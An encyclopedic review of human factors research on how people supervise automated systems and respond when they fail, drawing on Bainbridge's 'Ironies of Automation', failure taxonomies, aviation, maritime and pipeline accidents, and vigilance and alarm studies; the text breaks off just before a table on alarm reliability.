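# How people respond when automated systems fail, and the safeguards built for it

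## What people are left to do when a system runs itself

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Autopilots fly airliners, computers hold temperatures and pressures steady in refineries and power stations, pumps give drugs to hospital patients, and AI agents write and run software. Most of these systems still have a person nearby whose job includes stepping in when the machine stops working or starts doing the wrong thing. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people and technical systems work together, examine how well people do this and how engineers can help them. They draw on psychology experiments, control engineering and accident investigations.

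Strauch's *Ironies of Automation*, a tribute to an older paper with the same title, describes an accident on a cruise ship. The captain and his deputy had switched on the ship's integrated navigation system, a computer that steers between chosen points. They had entered a sea state that did not match the actual conditions, and the ship began to wander from side to side. Alarms sounded because the ship had reached its turn limit. To silence them, they raised the steering limit, which let the rudder swing further. About 17 minutes after switching the system on, they handed the watch to the second mate and left the bridge.

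Within minutes the turns grew much larger. The second mate did not know the settings, so he switched off the automatic steering and steered by hand, as operators learn to do with automation they do not understand. His corrections made each swing bigger than the last, until the ship heeled 24 degrees. The captain and his deputy ran back and steadied it, but 298 of the 4,454 people on board suffered injuries. None of the three officers had realised that the computer was steering as its logic and their settings required.

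### Supervisory control

Until he switched the system off, the second mate was supervising a computer that steered the ship. A helmsman with his hands on the wheel closes the control loop himself. This loop is the repeated cycle of measuring something, comparing it with a target, acting, and measuring again. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines supervisory control as an arrangement in which people set the starting conditions for a computer, watch it, adjust it now and then, and receive information from it, while the computer closes the loop through its own sensors and effectors (the parts that act on the world, such as a rudder or a valve). The paper also allows a looser sense, in which the computer turns a person's command into detailed actions without reporting back at once. Its examples are power plants, propulsion systems, modern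 aircraft, and command and communication systems.

An early work on the idea, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), reviewed ways to control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. An operator who moves such an arm over a slow link sees each movement late, so corrections overshoot. If a computer on the vehicle does the fine control, the delay no longer affects it, and the operator only needs to assign tasks and check the results.

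Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, lists six jobs for the supervisor:

1. planning
2. teaching the computer, which means giving it commands
3. monitoring what it does
4. discovering when it has failed or finished
5. intervening, by reprogramming it or taking manual control
6. learning from experience

When the system is working normally, the supervisor plans, teaches and monitors. A failure brings in the later jobs, in a rough sequence of five steps. The system fails. Someone notices, with or without an alarm. People diagnose the problem. They take over by hand or fall back on something simpler, such as a backup controller, a paper procedure or a shutdown. Then they recover by getting the system back to normal and repairing the damage.

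The steps need not come in that order, but skipping one tends to cause trouble later. The second mate noticed the swings and took over without diagnosing the problem. He may not have had time to. When a ship is already heeling, its officers have a short time budget, the interval between the failure and the moment when nobody can prevent harm.

### Stages, levels and the degree of automation

When an automated system fails, how much work returns to its supervisor depends on how much the machine was doing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) proposes a framework for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. It divides a task into four stages that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. At each stage, the machine can work at a lower or higher level,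 depending on how much it leaves to the person.

| Stage | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A monitor shows every reading and highlights the falling pressure | The monitor shows only the readings it classes as abnormal |
| Analysing it | Software lists several conditions that would fit the readings | Software gives one diagnosis |
| Choosing an action | Software lists possible treatments | Software picks a treatment and goes ahead unless a doctor vetoes it |
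| Carrying it out | A pump delivers a dose that a nurse has set and started | The pump starts, adjusts and stops the drug on its own |

The stages are partly independent. A hospital can fully automate diagnosis and let the doctor choose the treatment, or have the doctor make the diagnosis and a system choose the drug automatically. The levels in the third row follow the scale that Sheridan and Verplank's report is known for. At the low levels the computer offers options, at higher levels it acts unless a person objects, and at the top level it decides and acts alone.

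A system has a higher degree of automation if it works at a higher level within the same stage, reaches a later stage, or both. This definition ranks systems but has no units, so it can't show that one system is twice as automated as another. It can't rank some pairs at all. One program might give a firm diagnosis and stop there, while another lists possible diagnoses and possible treatments. The first works at a higher level but the second reaches a later stage, and the definition gives no way to weigh level against stage.

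The scheme describes machines better than it predicts people. In a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can differ frustratingly from what observers see in real plants. A control room crew does not work through four neat stages, but the scheme's vocabulary is still useful for saying what a machine has taken over, and so what its supervisor no longer does.

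### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of why the supervisor's job is difficult is Bainbridge's five-page paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances whose result is the opposite of what one might expect. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process industries, with some examples from the flight deck. Strauch recalls that four years earlier, the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station had led managers, designers and regulators to call for the removal of human operators from such systems.

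Bainbridge argued that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and inefficient will automate whatever he can. But designers make errors too, and she held that these can be a major source of operating problems. She gave no figures, and said that people who had collected them were reluctant to publish because the numbers were hard to interpret. More importantly, operators are left with the tasks that the designer could not think how to automate, and these may be an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job.

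In practice the collection comes down to monitoring the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, either calling someone more experienced or taking over.

People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies, which test how long people can keep watching for rare events, and wrote that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators write a log does not solve this, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm itself stops working. Checking a computer's decisions is even harder. When it decides faster than a person and uses more variables, its supervisor cannot verify each decision in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

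Automatic control can also hide a failure by correcting for it. Strauch's example is a Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to San Francisco, which lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. The uneven thrust pushed the nose to one side, and the autopilot held the course with larger and larger corrections until it reached its limit. Once the autopilot was no longer steering, the aircraft fell into a spiralling dive, and the pilots regained control with seconds to spare. Investigators faulted the captain for failing to monitor his instruments properly. The autopilot's masking of the failure seems to explain the accident better than the limits of vigilance, which Strauch also cites, because those limits apply when people watch a source on which little happens, and here an engine had failed.

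Taking over from an automated system requires skill. When experienced operators change the setting of a process by hand, they make few actions and the process moves smoothly to its new level, whereas beginners make it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, especially the judgement of how much to correct and when, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may be a beginner again. If he makes the process oscillate, he cannot easily tell whether the machine is still faulty or his own corrections are the cause. The second mate's experience on the cruise ship fits this description closely, although investigators also pointed to inadequate training in the navigation system, which is a different problem from lost skill.

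Taking over from an automated system also requires two kinds of knowledge. The first is general knowledge of the plant, which people acquire only by acting and seeing what happens, and retrieve efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The second is knowledge of what the process is doing now, which takes time to build up. Bainbridge observed that manual operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who must take over at once has no time to do this and has to act on minimal information.

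Calling a supervisor does not solve the problem, because the supervisor may be just as out of practice. In 2010 a pipeline burst near Marshall, Michigan, and alarms sounded almost immediately in a control centre in Edmonton. The operators thought a break in the flow of oil inside an intact pipe had caused them, and the supervisors they called in agreed. Nobody in the centre recognised the rupture for over 17 hours. The operators restarted the pumps twice, for almost an hour and a half in total, and more than 800,000 gallons of oil spilled.

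When an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, and controlling it will call for unusual actions. The operator therefore needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but has less skill and a heavier workload. Bainbridge concluded that automation leaves operators with a task that only someone already in continuous control could do. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice. Operators do not always accept this role. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

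### What the argument establishes

The claim that people keep the tasks designers cannot automate is almost true by definition when designers automate everything they can. It can be false when designers deliberately choose which tasks to leave to people. Most of the other premises are empirical: that people lose attention to a quiet display within half an hour, that their control skills and knowledge of the plant fade with disuse, that they need many minutes to form a current picture of the process, and that they have to take over at harder moments than average. Experiments or accident records could show any of these to be wrong or exaggerated.

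Bainbridge's support for these claims was uneven. She cited studies on the limits of vigilance and on the difference between experienced and inexperienced operators, but nothing to show that physical skills fade. To show that knowledge fades, she asked readers to think of a subject they had passed an exam in at school. She also did not say how quickly skills fade or how long a safe takeover takes.

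Later writers have applied this idea well beyond process plants. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, use "irony" for any solution that worsens the problem it was meant to solve, and apply the idea to the field's own remedies, including training and procedures. Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* to see what they imply for office automation, such as software that moves a case from one department to the next. They expect the same pattern there, with people coming to rely on the system, losing their knowledge of the process through inactivity and struggling to react when it fails. Most of the research they reviewed concerns hands-on control, often in emergencies, and they leave open whether it applies to offices.

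The main reply to Bainbridge, which is consistent with most of her premises, is that automation can make each failure harder to handle and still reduce the total number of accidents, because it removes so many of the errors people make in routine work. As a hypothetical example, suppose people doing a job by hand cause ten accidents per million hours. A machine that takes over the job fails twenty times per million hours, and its out-of-practice supervisors mishandle one failure in five, causing four accidents. Supervisors who had stayed in practice might have mishandled only one failure in twenty, causing one accident. The machine therefore prevents six accidents, but three of the remaining four result from the loss of readiness that Bainbridge described.

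Airliners are the usual real-world example. Fatal accidents per flight fell over the same decades that flight decks became more automated, but engines, navigation aids and training also improved, so nobody can credit automation with the whole gain. Accident cases cannot settle how automation affects safety either, because they leave out the flights and voyages on which it prevented an error or a person took over smoothly. Strauch also chose his cases because they fit Bainbridge's predictions.

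In some of the experiments that Bainbridge herself reviewed, people also did better with automation under certain conditions. In one pair of results, people controlled a single variable better by hand, but did better with an autopilot in a cockpit simulator, where they had many other tasks. In another study, pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply in abnormal weather but more deeply when the aircraft had an emergency, presumably because the autopilot freed them to think.

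Bainbridge argued that the right response to a failure depends on how fast it develops and whether the process can stop. Where a shutdown is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so someone or something has to stabilise it. If the process can run without intervention for several minutes, operators have time to work out what is happening. If they have less time than that, practising responses on a realistic simulator may give them some more. Failures that develop within a few seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, need a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the plant.

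## What counts as a functional failure

Bainbridge matched the response to the failure, but people do not always agree that a system has failed. An engineer may ask whether a part has broken or a program has departed from its specification, while a pilot or a nurse needs to know whether the system still does the job they rely on it for. A functional failure occurs when the system no longer does that job, even if no component has broken.

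Suppose a pump that automatically adjusts a patient's drug dose is plugged into the wall when its battery dies. A component has broken, but the patient still gets the drug. If the power then goes out, the pump stops and the patient gets nothing. A pump that works exactly as specified can also give a harmful dose if the patient has a condition its designers did not foresee.

A system can fail even when each device in it works as designed. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) describes hospital monitoring devices that each meet their own standards but together wear out the staff's attention to alarms, which can lead to medical errors. *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule and Knowledge Taxonomy* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes an airliner that lost a panel from its fuselage in flight. When the cabin pressure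 dropped, a device opened the flight-deck door as designed, but the door slammed into a lavatory door and unintentionally blocked it.

The answer also depends on where the automation ends. A sensor that feeds a computer may technically not be part of the automation, so a designer can say that the automation worked and the sensor failed. Van Paassen and colleagues point out that operators care about functions, and regard any fault that deprives them of the automation's help as a failure of the automation. SAE International, the engineering society whose levels of driving automation carmakers use, reserves the term "system failure" for malfunctions. By that standard, a car that steers badly because it has reached the limits of its design has not failed, even though its driver still has to take the wheel.

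A drawback of the functional definition is that it depends on what people expect. Chiou asks who sets the expectation and who judges whether the system has met it: the organisation's own evaluators, a court, or society at large. A driver may rely on a car to stop for every obstacle even though its maker never promised that. When the car does not stop, the driver faces the same emergency as if the brakes had broken. The definition covers what the driver has to respond to but does not determine who is at fault.

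### How failures differ for the person facing them

Some systems report their own failures. A car that can no longer find the lane markings may issue a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume control. The driver then knows that a failure has occurred and that it is time to act. In a silent failure, the system gives no such signal, so someone has to notice the problem before anyone can respond. Wang and He (2026) describe how this happens in automated driving. The system misses a hazard or plans a path that conflicts with one, but it keeps control of the car and never issues a takeover request because its own data contain no sign of a problem.

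A silent failure may still show in the machine's behavior. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, found that how quickly drivers responded to a steering failure, and how they corrected it, varied systematically with its severity. Drivers therefore have some information even without an alarm, though how much depends on the fault.

A failure can also be total or partial. After a total failure, the person takes over the whole task, but after a partial one they have to work out which functions still work and may keep relying on one that does not. The difference can affect who seems to be at fault. Gyrd Skraaning, who studies control-room operators at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, and his co-author Greg Jamieson had attributed the crash of Indonesia AirAsia Flight 8501 to the pilots' misconception. After reading another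 researcher's account of the accident, they suggested that it might instead belong under a new entry in their list of failures, for automation that loses only some of its functions.

Several functions can fail together because they share a cause. van Paassen and colleagues describe this happening when one sensor feeds many functions, as in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. On aircraft whose functions run separately, one bad sensor can set off several alarms, each with its own checklist, and pilots may treat a single problem as several. Newer aircraft integrate these functions and compare several inputs, so a single bad sensor is less likely to disrupt these functions. But the integrated system's actions are harder to understand, and pilots who see a surprising indication have to work out its cause in a way that is more like debugging a program than finding the right page in a manual.

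### A taxonomy of failure mechanisms

Researchers who simulate failures in experiments have to decide which events qualify. In one nuclear control-room experiment by Jamieson and Skraaning, a relief valve stuck open, so the conditions for the next step of an automated procedure were not met and the automation could not proceed. Critics objected that the valve had failed, not the automation. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2023), Skraaning and Jamieson argued that a definition limited to faults in the automation itself is too narrow, and that one covering any unexpected behaviour by the automation is too broad.

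They proposed a taxonomy of mechanisms instead. They define a mechanism as a characteristic pattern in how components, software, automatic systems and operators work badly, alone or together. It is neither the root cause of an accident nor the operators' response to it. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists the mechanisms in four groups, and the table gives a selection.

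| Group | What goes wrong | Examples of mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failures | The automation itself loses a capability | It loses power; its hardware malfunctions; a programming error produces missing or wrong output |
| Systemic automation failures | The automation works badly with the equipment, logic or other automation around it | A faulty sensor triggers erratic behaviour; two automatic systems compromise each other; automation hides a broken component |
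| Human-automation interaction breakdowns | The design of the automation does not suit the people who use it | It enters a hidden mode; it blocks a critical action by the operator; its promoters present it as more capable than it is |
| Human and organisational slips or misconceptions | People or organisations set up, understand or use the automation wrongly | Someone switches it off by accident; operators misunderstand its logic; they lack training |

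The taxonomy classifies the first three groups as challenges that automation creates for people. It excludes the slips and misconceptions from that category, which became one of its most disputed choices.

The groups can be hard to tell apart. The psychologist Shayne Loft asked how hidden flaws in a system's logic, which are systemic failures, differ from hidden modes of operation, which are interaction breakdowns. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that designers usually include hidden modes on purpose, even if unwisely, whereas flaws in the logic are mistakes. This distinction is little help to operators when a machine behaves strangely, because they cannot see what its designers intended. Skraaning and Jamieson accept that mechanisms in different groups can affect operators in similar ways. They grouped the mechanisms by shared characteristics, as biologists traditionally grouped species,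 rather than by effect.

After the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* invited responses to their article, Skraaning and Jamieson replied to fifteen commentaries with a revised taxonomy. They conceded that they should have included designers' lack of foresight from the start. They welcomed the suggestion that loss of hydraulic or pneumatic power be listed with loss of electrical power. They saw Kenya Airways Flight 507 as a reason to add cases where someone fails to switch automation on, since the original list covered only switching it on or off by accident. The nuclear specialist Emilie Roth drew their attention to the accidents at Fukushima Daiichi, where similar reactors hit by the same disaster had different outcomes because of how their automatic components and logic interacted.

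The revision kept the slips outside the other groups. However, the authors acknowledged that each added detail makes the descriptions of mechanisms harder to follow, and that details such as weather may not carry over from one industry to another.

### Two accidents

In February 2009, Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 was approaching Amsterdam with its autopilot and autothrottle, the computer that sets engine power, switched on. One of its two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground, falsely showed the aircraft at ground level. According to van Paassen and colleagues, the autothrottle then went into flare mode, the setting for the moments before touchdown, and reduced power. The autopilot meanwhile kept the aircraft on its descent path, which it could do only by raising the nose as the speed fell. The aircraft stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and crashed.

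The altimeter was the broken component. The autothrottle did what its designers intended for an aircraft about to land, but it stopped holding a safe speed, which the crew relied on it to do. Skraaning and Jamieson find two mechanisms in the accident: the automation worked as intended outside the conditions it was designed for, which is a systemic failure, and it entered an unexpected mode, which is an interaction breakdown. Two more systemic mechanisms from their list seem to fit: the faulty sensor and the two automatic systems compromising each other. The taxonomy can therefore place one accident in more than one group, which helps an investigator or experimenter list everything that went wrong between the altimeter and the stall.

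The failure was silent for the crew because no alarm indicated that the altimeter was wrong. It was also partial because the autopilot was still holding the correct path.

Air Transat Flight 236 is harder to classify. In August 2001 the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic when it began to leak fuel at its right engine. Its fuel system automatically moved fuel forward from a tank in the tail, which topped up the leaking side and delayed the warning that the wings held unequal amounts. When the warning came, the pilots opened a valve that let fuel from the intact side reach the leaking engine. Both engines eventually stopped. The pilots glided to a landing in the Azores, and everyone survived.

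Skraaning and Jamieson class this accident as a systemic failure in which automation camouflages a broken component. But the fuel transfer did everything the pilots relied on it to do, so on a strict reading of the functional definition it had not failed. The pilots lacked timely information about the fuel, which they relied on the aircraft as a whole to provide. The functional definition can cover this accident only if the function includes keeping the crew informed, and that seems right for any system that people supervise. After reading the commentaries, Skraaning and Jamieson saw grounds to widen the mechanism beyond broken components, because automation can also compensate for unusual control conditions until it switches off and leaves the pilots to deal with them, as on Aeroflot Nord Flight 821. The autopilot of the Boeing 747 that lost power in one engine at 41,000 feet had hidden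 the problem in much the same way.

### Objections to the taxonomy

Mica Endsley, best known for her research on how well operators understand what is going on, has disputed Skraaning and Jamieson's findings on the degree of automation. She also objected that their taxonomy does not separate causes from effects. For example, it lists a wrong mental model of the automation as a human slip, but that may result from automation that does not show how it works, which it lists as an interaction breakdown. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that a taxonomy classifies things, and that they would have drawn a causal diagram to show causes. They also doubt that accidents follow a single line from cause to effect.

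That reply is fair as far as it goes, but Endsley also pointed out that no evidence shows people responding differently to the different categories, which matters more for anyone who has to prepare people for failures. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted this criticism. Skraaning describes planned experiments in which individual operators run a simulated small nuclear reactor. In these scenarios the automation pursues its own goals without registering faults in the plant, masks those faults, or works against other automatic systems. The experiments are meant to find out whether systemic failures make people perform worse, and then to test ways of helping them.

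Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, would rather study what the automation tells its crew. He argues that the interface should show the following:

- the automation's state and its current targets
- its limits in reaching those targets, and whether it is close to an operational boundary
- whether its data are valid, and whether what it is doing is reasonable in the circumstances
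- how the crew can intervene

Skraaning and Jamieson called this focus self-limiting and said researchers should understand the recurring mechanisms before designing remedies. The Amsterdam accident supports Mumaw to some extent. The aircraft had a second, working radio altimeter, so a system that compared the two could have warned the crew that one reading was suspect. But an interface can only display what some part of the system has detected. If a car's software misses a pedestrian and no other sensor contradicts it, the screen cannot warn the driver. Deciding what to display therefore requires the knowledge of mechanisms that Mumaw wants to leave to others.

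Chiou worries about how people will use the labels after an accident. The term "automation failure" directs investigators to the technology and how its makers tested it, while "human performance challenges" directs them to the operator's training and responsibility. Neither directs them to the organisations and regulators that already knew about a problem. She suggests letting one problem carry several labels. Inadequate training might then count as both a human slip and an interaction breakdown, since a better design might have needed less training, and the people responsible for each would have to solve the problem together.

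Skraaning and Jamieson answered that assigning blame was never their purpose. They noted that their list already traces most of the slips to causes such as poor usability, inadequate training and excessive workload, and they reworded some entries to prevent misreading. Chiou had already argued that a label can mislead people whatever its author intended.

In *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, Cooke objects that the taxonomy excludes human slips. She thinks researchers should study how the whole system of people and machines responds, because one failure spreads through many of its parts. In one experiment she describes, teams of three took reconnaissance photographs with a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. In some runs, the location displays failed, and the team members worked around the gap by telling one another what they knew. In others, an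 experimenter played an autonomous teammate that made errors, such as misunderstanding what the others said. The two participants could only keep repeating their requests. They often gave up and moved to the next target without a photograph, and some thought the mistakes must be their own, because they assumed an intelligent system would know the task better than they did.

Cooke attributes the difference to people's higher expectations of intelligent systems. But the two failures also differed in other ways. Someone else on the team can supply a missing piece of information, whereas a teammate who will not carry out a request may be impossible to replace. The experiment still suggests that the type of failure changes how people respond, which is the kind of evidence Endsley found missing. Its two types do not exactly match the taxonomy's groups.

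Skraaning and Jamieson say they sympathise with studying whole systems, but that even a realistic simulator can reproduce only some of the social and organisational setting. They also worry that a category broad enough to cover every bad outcome would no longer distinguish anything.

van Paassen and colleagues offer a different way to classify failures, based on the engineer Jens Rasmussen's three types of human behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is smooth, practised action such as steering. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a familiar situation and applies a stored response. In knowledge-based behaviour, the person reasons from an understanding of how things work. They argue that present automation does the equivalent of the first two but not the third, and they divide failures into four classes:

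- basic failures, when hardware, sensors or a power supply fail
- design-induced failures, when the automation follows its rules in a situation where they do not serve the user's goal
- coordination failures, when people cannot see, understand or override what the automation is doing
- systemic failures, when several automatic functions interfere with one another or overload the operator

Skraaning and Jamieson found that the first two classes matched skill-based and rule-based behaviour well and the last two less clearly. They also class a faulty sensor as a systemic failure, whereas van Paassen and colleagues class it as a basic one. The scheme's main advantage is that it identifies what the human has to contribute. The autothrottle over Amsterdam applied its rule for an aircraft near the ground. It could not reason that the reading had to be wrong because the aircraft was still well above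 the ground and some distance from the runway. A person could have done so, but only after learning what reading the autothrottle was using.

### Which failures experiments simulate

Kanaan and Donmez, who work on driving automation, used the taxonomy to check which failures researchers study. They reviewed 164 studies and matched 93 failure events to the taxonomy. Skraaning and Jamieson report that 82 involved automation entering an unexpected or hidden mode, and 22 involved takeovers that could have resulted from faults in the automation's own logic, programming or hardware. Only two studies simulated a systemic failure. These figures add up to 106, so some events must fall into more than one group.

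The count partly contradicted Skraaning and Jamieson's belief that experiments almost always simulate a sudden, unexplained loss of function, since hidden modes are far more common in driving research. But it supported their broader complaint that experiments cover a narrow range of failures. Kanaan and Donmez concluded that many of the studies used similar takeover scenarios, which may not capture the variety of real failures. They suggested several explanations: researchers have to guess how new technology will fail, realistic scenarios are expensive, some research questions do not need varied failures, and familiar scenarios are convenient. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma argue that most takeover experiments bear little resemblance to real automated driving, and that research from the previous century could already have supplied their results.

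None of the fifteen commentaries defended the usual choice of failures as realistic. The results could still be right, because a narrow set of scenarios would be enough if people respond in much the same way to every type of failure, and Endsley argued that nobody has shown otherwise. But some differences between failures seem too large to ignore. An experiment in which the car asks the driver to take over measures how people respond once they know something is wrong. It leaves out the time needed to notice a silent failure, and it does not test whether people can find the single cause behind several alarms. The outcomes of Flight 1951 and Flight 236 both depended on such steps.

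Laboratory studies may also underestimate how capable people are. Loft notes that participants in most studies, including his own, see a fixed number of failures at random moments, so they can learn only how often the system fails. In the aviation and defence settings he has observed, failures depend on the circumstances, and experienced operators learn to predict when they will have to step in.

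## Noticing that a system has failed

The longer people take to notice a failure, the less time they have to respond. They miss failures mainly because their attention fades when they watch for something that rarely happens, and because they turn to other work once they trust a system.

### Fading attention and trust

Vigilance studies, on which Bainbridge relied, also show what helps people keep watching. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on detecting failures, reports that people in these studies catch more signals when the signals are frequent, strong and long-lasting. Loud noise, stimulants and the threat of electric shock also help. The supervisor of a reliable automated system works in the opposite conditions, in a calm room where a signal may come once in several years.

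Most supervisors also have other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, tested how this affects monitoring. Participants in a simplified flight simulator tracked a target and managed fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected most of the faults. Participants had to catch the faults it missed. Those whose automation was equally reliable throughout caught about 33% of these faults, while those whose automation switched between high and low reliability every ten minutes caught about 82%.

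When the researchers took away the other two tasks, people caught nearly all the faults, even with steady automation. The gauges were no easier to read, so the people who had missed faults were probably looking elsewhere. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made failures rarer, with only one in a half-hour session. People who had other tasks were more likely to miss it near the end of the session than near the beginning, which suggests that fading attention and competing work can together cause people to miss failures.

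Gawron also describes a comparison from a 1996 book chapter by Parasuraman, Molloy and two colleagues. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while either looking for engine malfunctions unaided or supervising automation that looked for them. Unaided people detected 70% of the malfunctions, and people with automation detected fewer than 40%. Pilots with automation detected more, but still fewer than 60%. In another experiment in the chapter, people caught fewer of the automation's failures the more reliable it was.

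Researchers often call it complacency when people miss a system's failure. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, a US scheme that collects incident reports from pilots and others, defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may make people less vigilant because they assume without justification that the system is in a satisfactory state. This definition implies that the person is at fault, but a low detection rate doesn't show that. Someone who rarely checks a gauge because it has almost never been wrong may be using their time sensibly. To call them complacent, a researcher has to show that they checked less often than was warranted by the gauge's record and the harm a missed failure could do.

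It is also unclear whether some people are complacent by nature. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes a NASA study in which 40 students answered a questionnaire about their trust in automation, then tracked a target, managed fuel and monitored an automated system. Students who scored above average for complacency were worse at monitoring, but they were also worse at tracking, which they did by hand, so trust in automation can't be the whole explanation. Complacency scores correlated strongly, at about 0.71, with answers about everyday lapses such as failing to notice road signs, so the questionnaire may partly measure how easily people's attention wanders.

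Reports from real flights also suggest that competing work matters more than blind trust. Jones and Endsley (1996) analysed 143 incidents from the Aviation Safety Reporting System in which people had lost situation awareness, the knowledge of what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Failing to monitor was the biggest problem, and the most frequent reason was distraction by another task. Gawron gives the example of an Eastern Air Lines jet that crashed near Miami in December 1972 after its crew became absorbed in a landing-gear light that would not come on and did not notice that the aircraft was losing height. Incident reports are weaker evidence than experiments, though, because people describing their own mistakes may find it easier to admit being busy than trusting the machine too much.

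People do not always stop using automation when they see it fail. Gawron cites experiments by Victor Riley in which students could hand a simple sorting task to an automatic system. About as many used it after it had failed as before. In a follow-up with pilots, a third of the pilots kept using it the whole time it was failing.

### Watching a system or controlling it

Early simulator studies disagreed about whether giving people back some control of an automated task helps them notice failures. It should help if people stop attending to tasks that a machine is doing.

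Ephrath and Curry (1977) had 15 professional pilots land an aircraft simulator with no view outside. The pilots controlled the aircraft's sideways movement, its vertical movement, both or neither, and the autopilot did the rest. They took longer to detect a failure in an axis they were flying by hand than in one the autopilot was flying. The only failures they missed were in axes they were flying themselves.

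In Kessel and Wickens (1978), participants either used a joystick to follow a moving target on a screen or watched a machine do it, and pulled a trigger when they thought the system had started to respond differently to its controls. Those using the joystick detected the changes faster and more accurately. The researchers thought these participants could feel the change through the joystick, so they repeated the experiment with a joystick that offered no resistance. Performance did not drop, which counts against that explanation. People who give a command may instead know what should happen next, so they can tell when something else happens.

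A later experiment by Wickens and Kessel added a second task. Mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting failures when they were watching the system, and a second tracking task made them worse when they were controlling the system themselves. The researchers concluded that automation does not necessarily reduce a person's workload and may only change which mental resources the job uses.

In 1981, William Rouse, an engineer who studied human control of complex systems, proposed a way to reconcile the two sets of findings. He suggested that controlling a system helps people detect failures if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use those cues, and that otherwise it only adds work. Following a target on a screen would meet both conditions, but landing a simulated airliner in gusty wind with no outside view might leave too little attention.

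Gawron finds Rouse's explanation plausible, but some of the evidence she reports does not fit it well. Ephrath and Curry found that detection times did not rise steadily with workload, and concluded that what the pilots were controlling had an effect of its own. Gawron's summary also states that the pilots' workload rose as more of the flight became automatic. This may be an error in the summary, but Rouse's explanation requires workload to fall. In the engine-monitoring comparison, the people who looked for malfunctions unaided had to look at the gauges. They presumably had more to do than those with automation, but they still detected more malfunctions. Handing work back to people may therefore help them notice a failure only when the work makes them look at the part that fails.

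### How visible the failure is

Some failures are hard to notice even for people who are looking for them. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron reviews, the autopilot failed during the final approach to landing. When it stopped controlling the aircraft, pilots missed the failure in 39 of 216 cases. When it steered the aircraft off course by a quarter of a degree per second, they missed only 5 of 216. An aircraft may fly on almost as before for a while after its autopilot stops, whereas a steady drift produces a growing error. Pilots without a warning light took nearly 16 seconds on average to detect that the autopilot had stopped and about 7 seconds to detect the drift.

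Beringer and Harris (1997) tested 24 pilots, with 290 to 10,000 flying hours, on faults that varied in how obvious they were. The table gives the shortest and longest times before a pilot recognised or responded to each fault.

| Fault | Shortest time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| The autopilot tilts the nose by 0.2 degrees per second | 0.33 seconds | 73.7 seconds |
| The instrument that shows the aircraft's attitude slowly drifts | 12.7 seconds | 263 seconds |
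| The nose pitches down and keeps going | 3.6 seconds | 15.8 seconds |
| The aircraft rolls by 12 to 15 degrees per second | 1.1 seconds | 4.9 seconds |

The shortest time in the first row is unlikely to be a real detection, because the nose would have moved less than a tenth of a degree. That pilot may have been reacting to something else. Pilots took longest to notice the drifting instrument, and one needed more than four minutes. Pilots flying without an outside view normally use this instrument to judge whether the aircraft is level, so they had to compare it with other instruments to find the fault.

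The range within each row matters as much as the difference between rows. A safeguard that relies on pilots noticing a slow drift in the typical time will fail when the pilot is one of the slowest. Drivers vary similarly in how quickly they notice that a car has failed silently, which affects how much time they have left to take over.

### Alarms and false alarms

In the 1968 study, pilots missed fewer failures when they had a warning light. An alarm is not subject to boredom, and it can draw a person's attention back from other work. But it has to distinguish failures from normal variation, and the two can look alike. Setting an alarm to sound only at larger deviations reduces false alarms, but it will then catch some failures late or miss them.

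The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how often the system fails. Suppose a system fails once in 10,000 hours, and its alarm catches 99% of failures but gives one false alarm every 1,000 hours. Over 10,000 hours it gives, on average, 0.99 true alarms and 10 false ones, so about 9% of its alarms are real.

In general, the share of alarms that are real is

*p* = *hf* / (*hf* + *a*)

where *f* is the number of failures per hour, *h* is the proportion of failures that the alarm catches, and *a* is the number of false alarms per hour. The next table shows how the answer changes when the designer improves one part of the example at a time.

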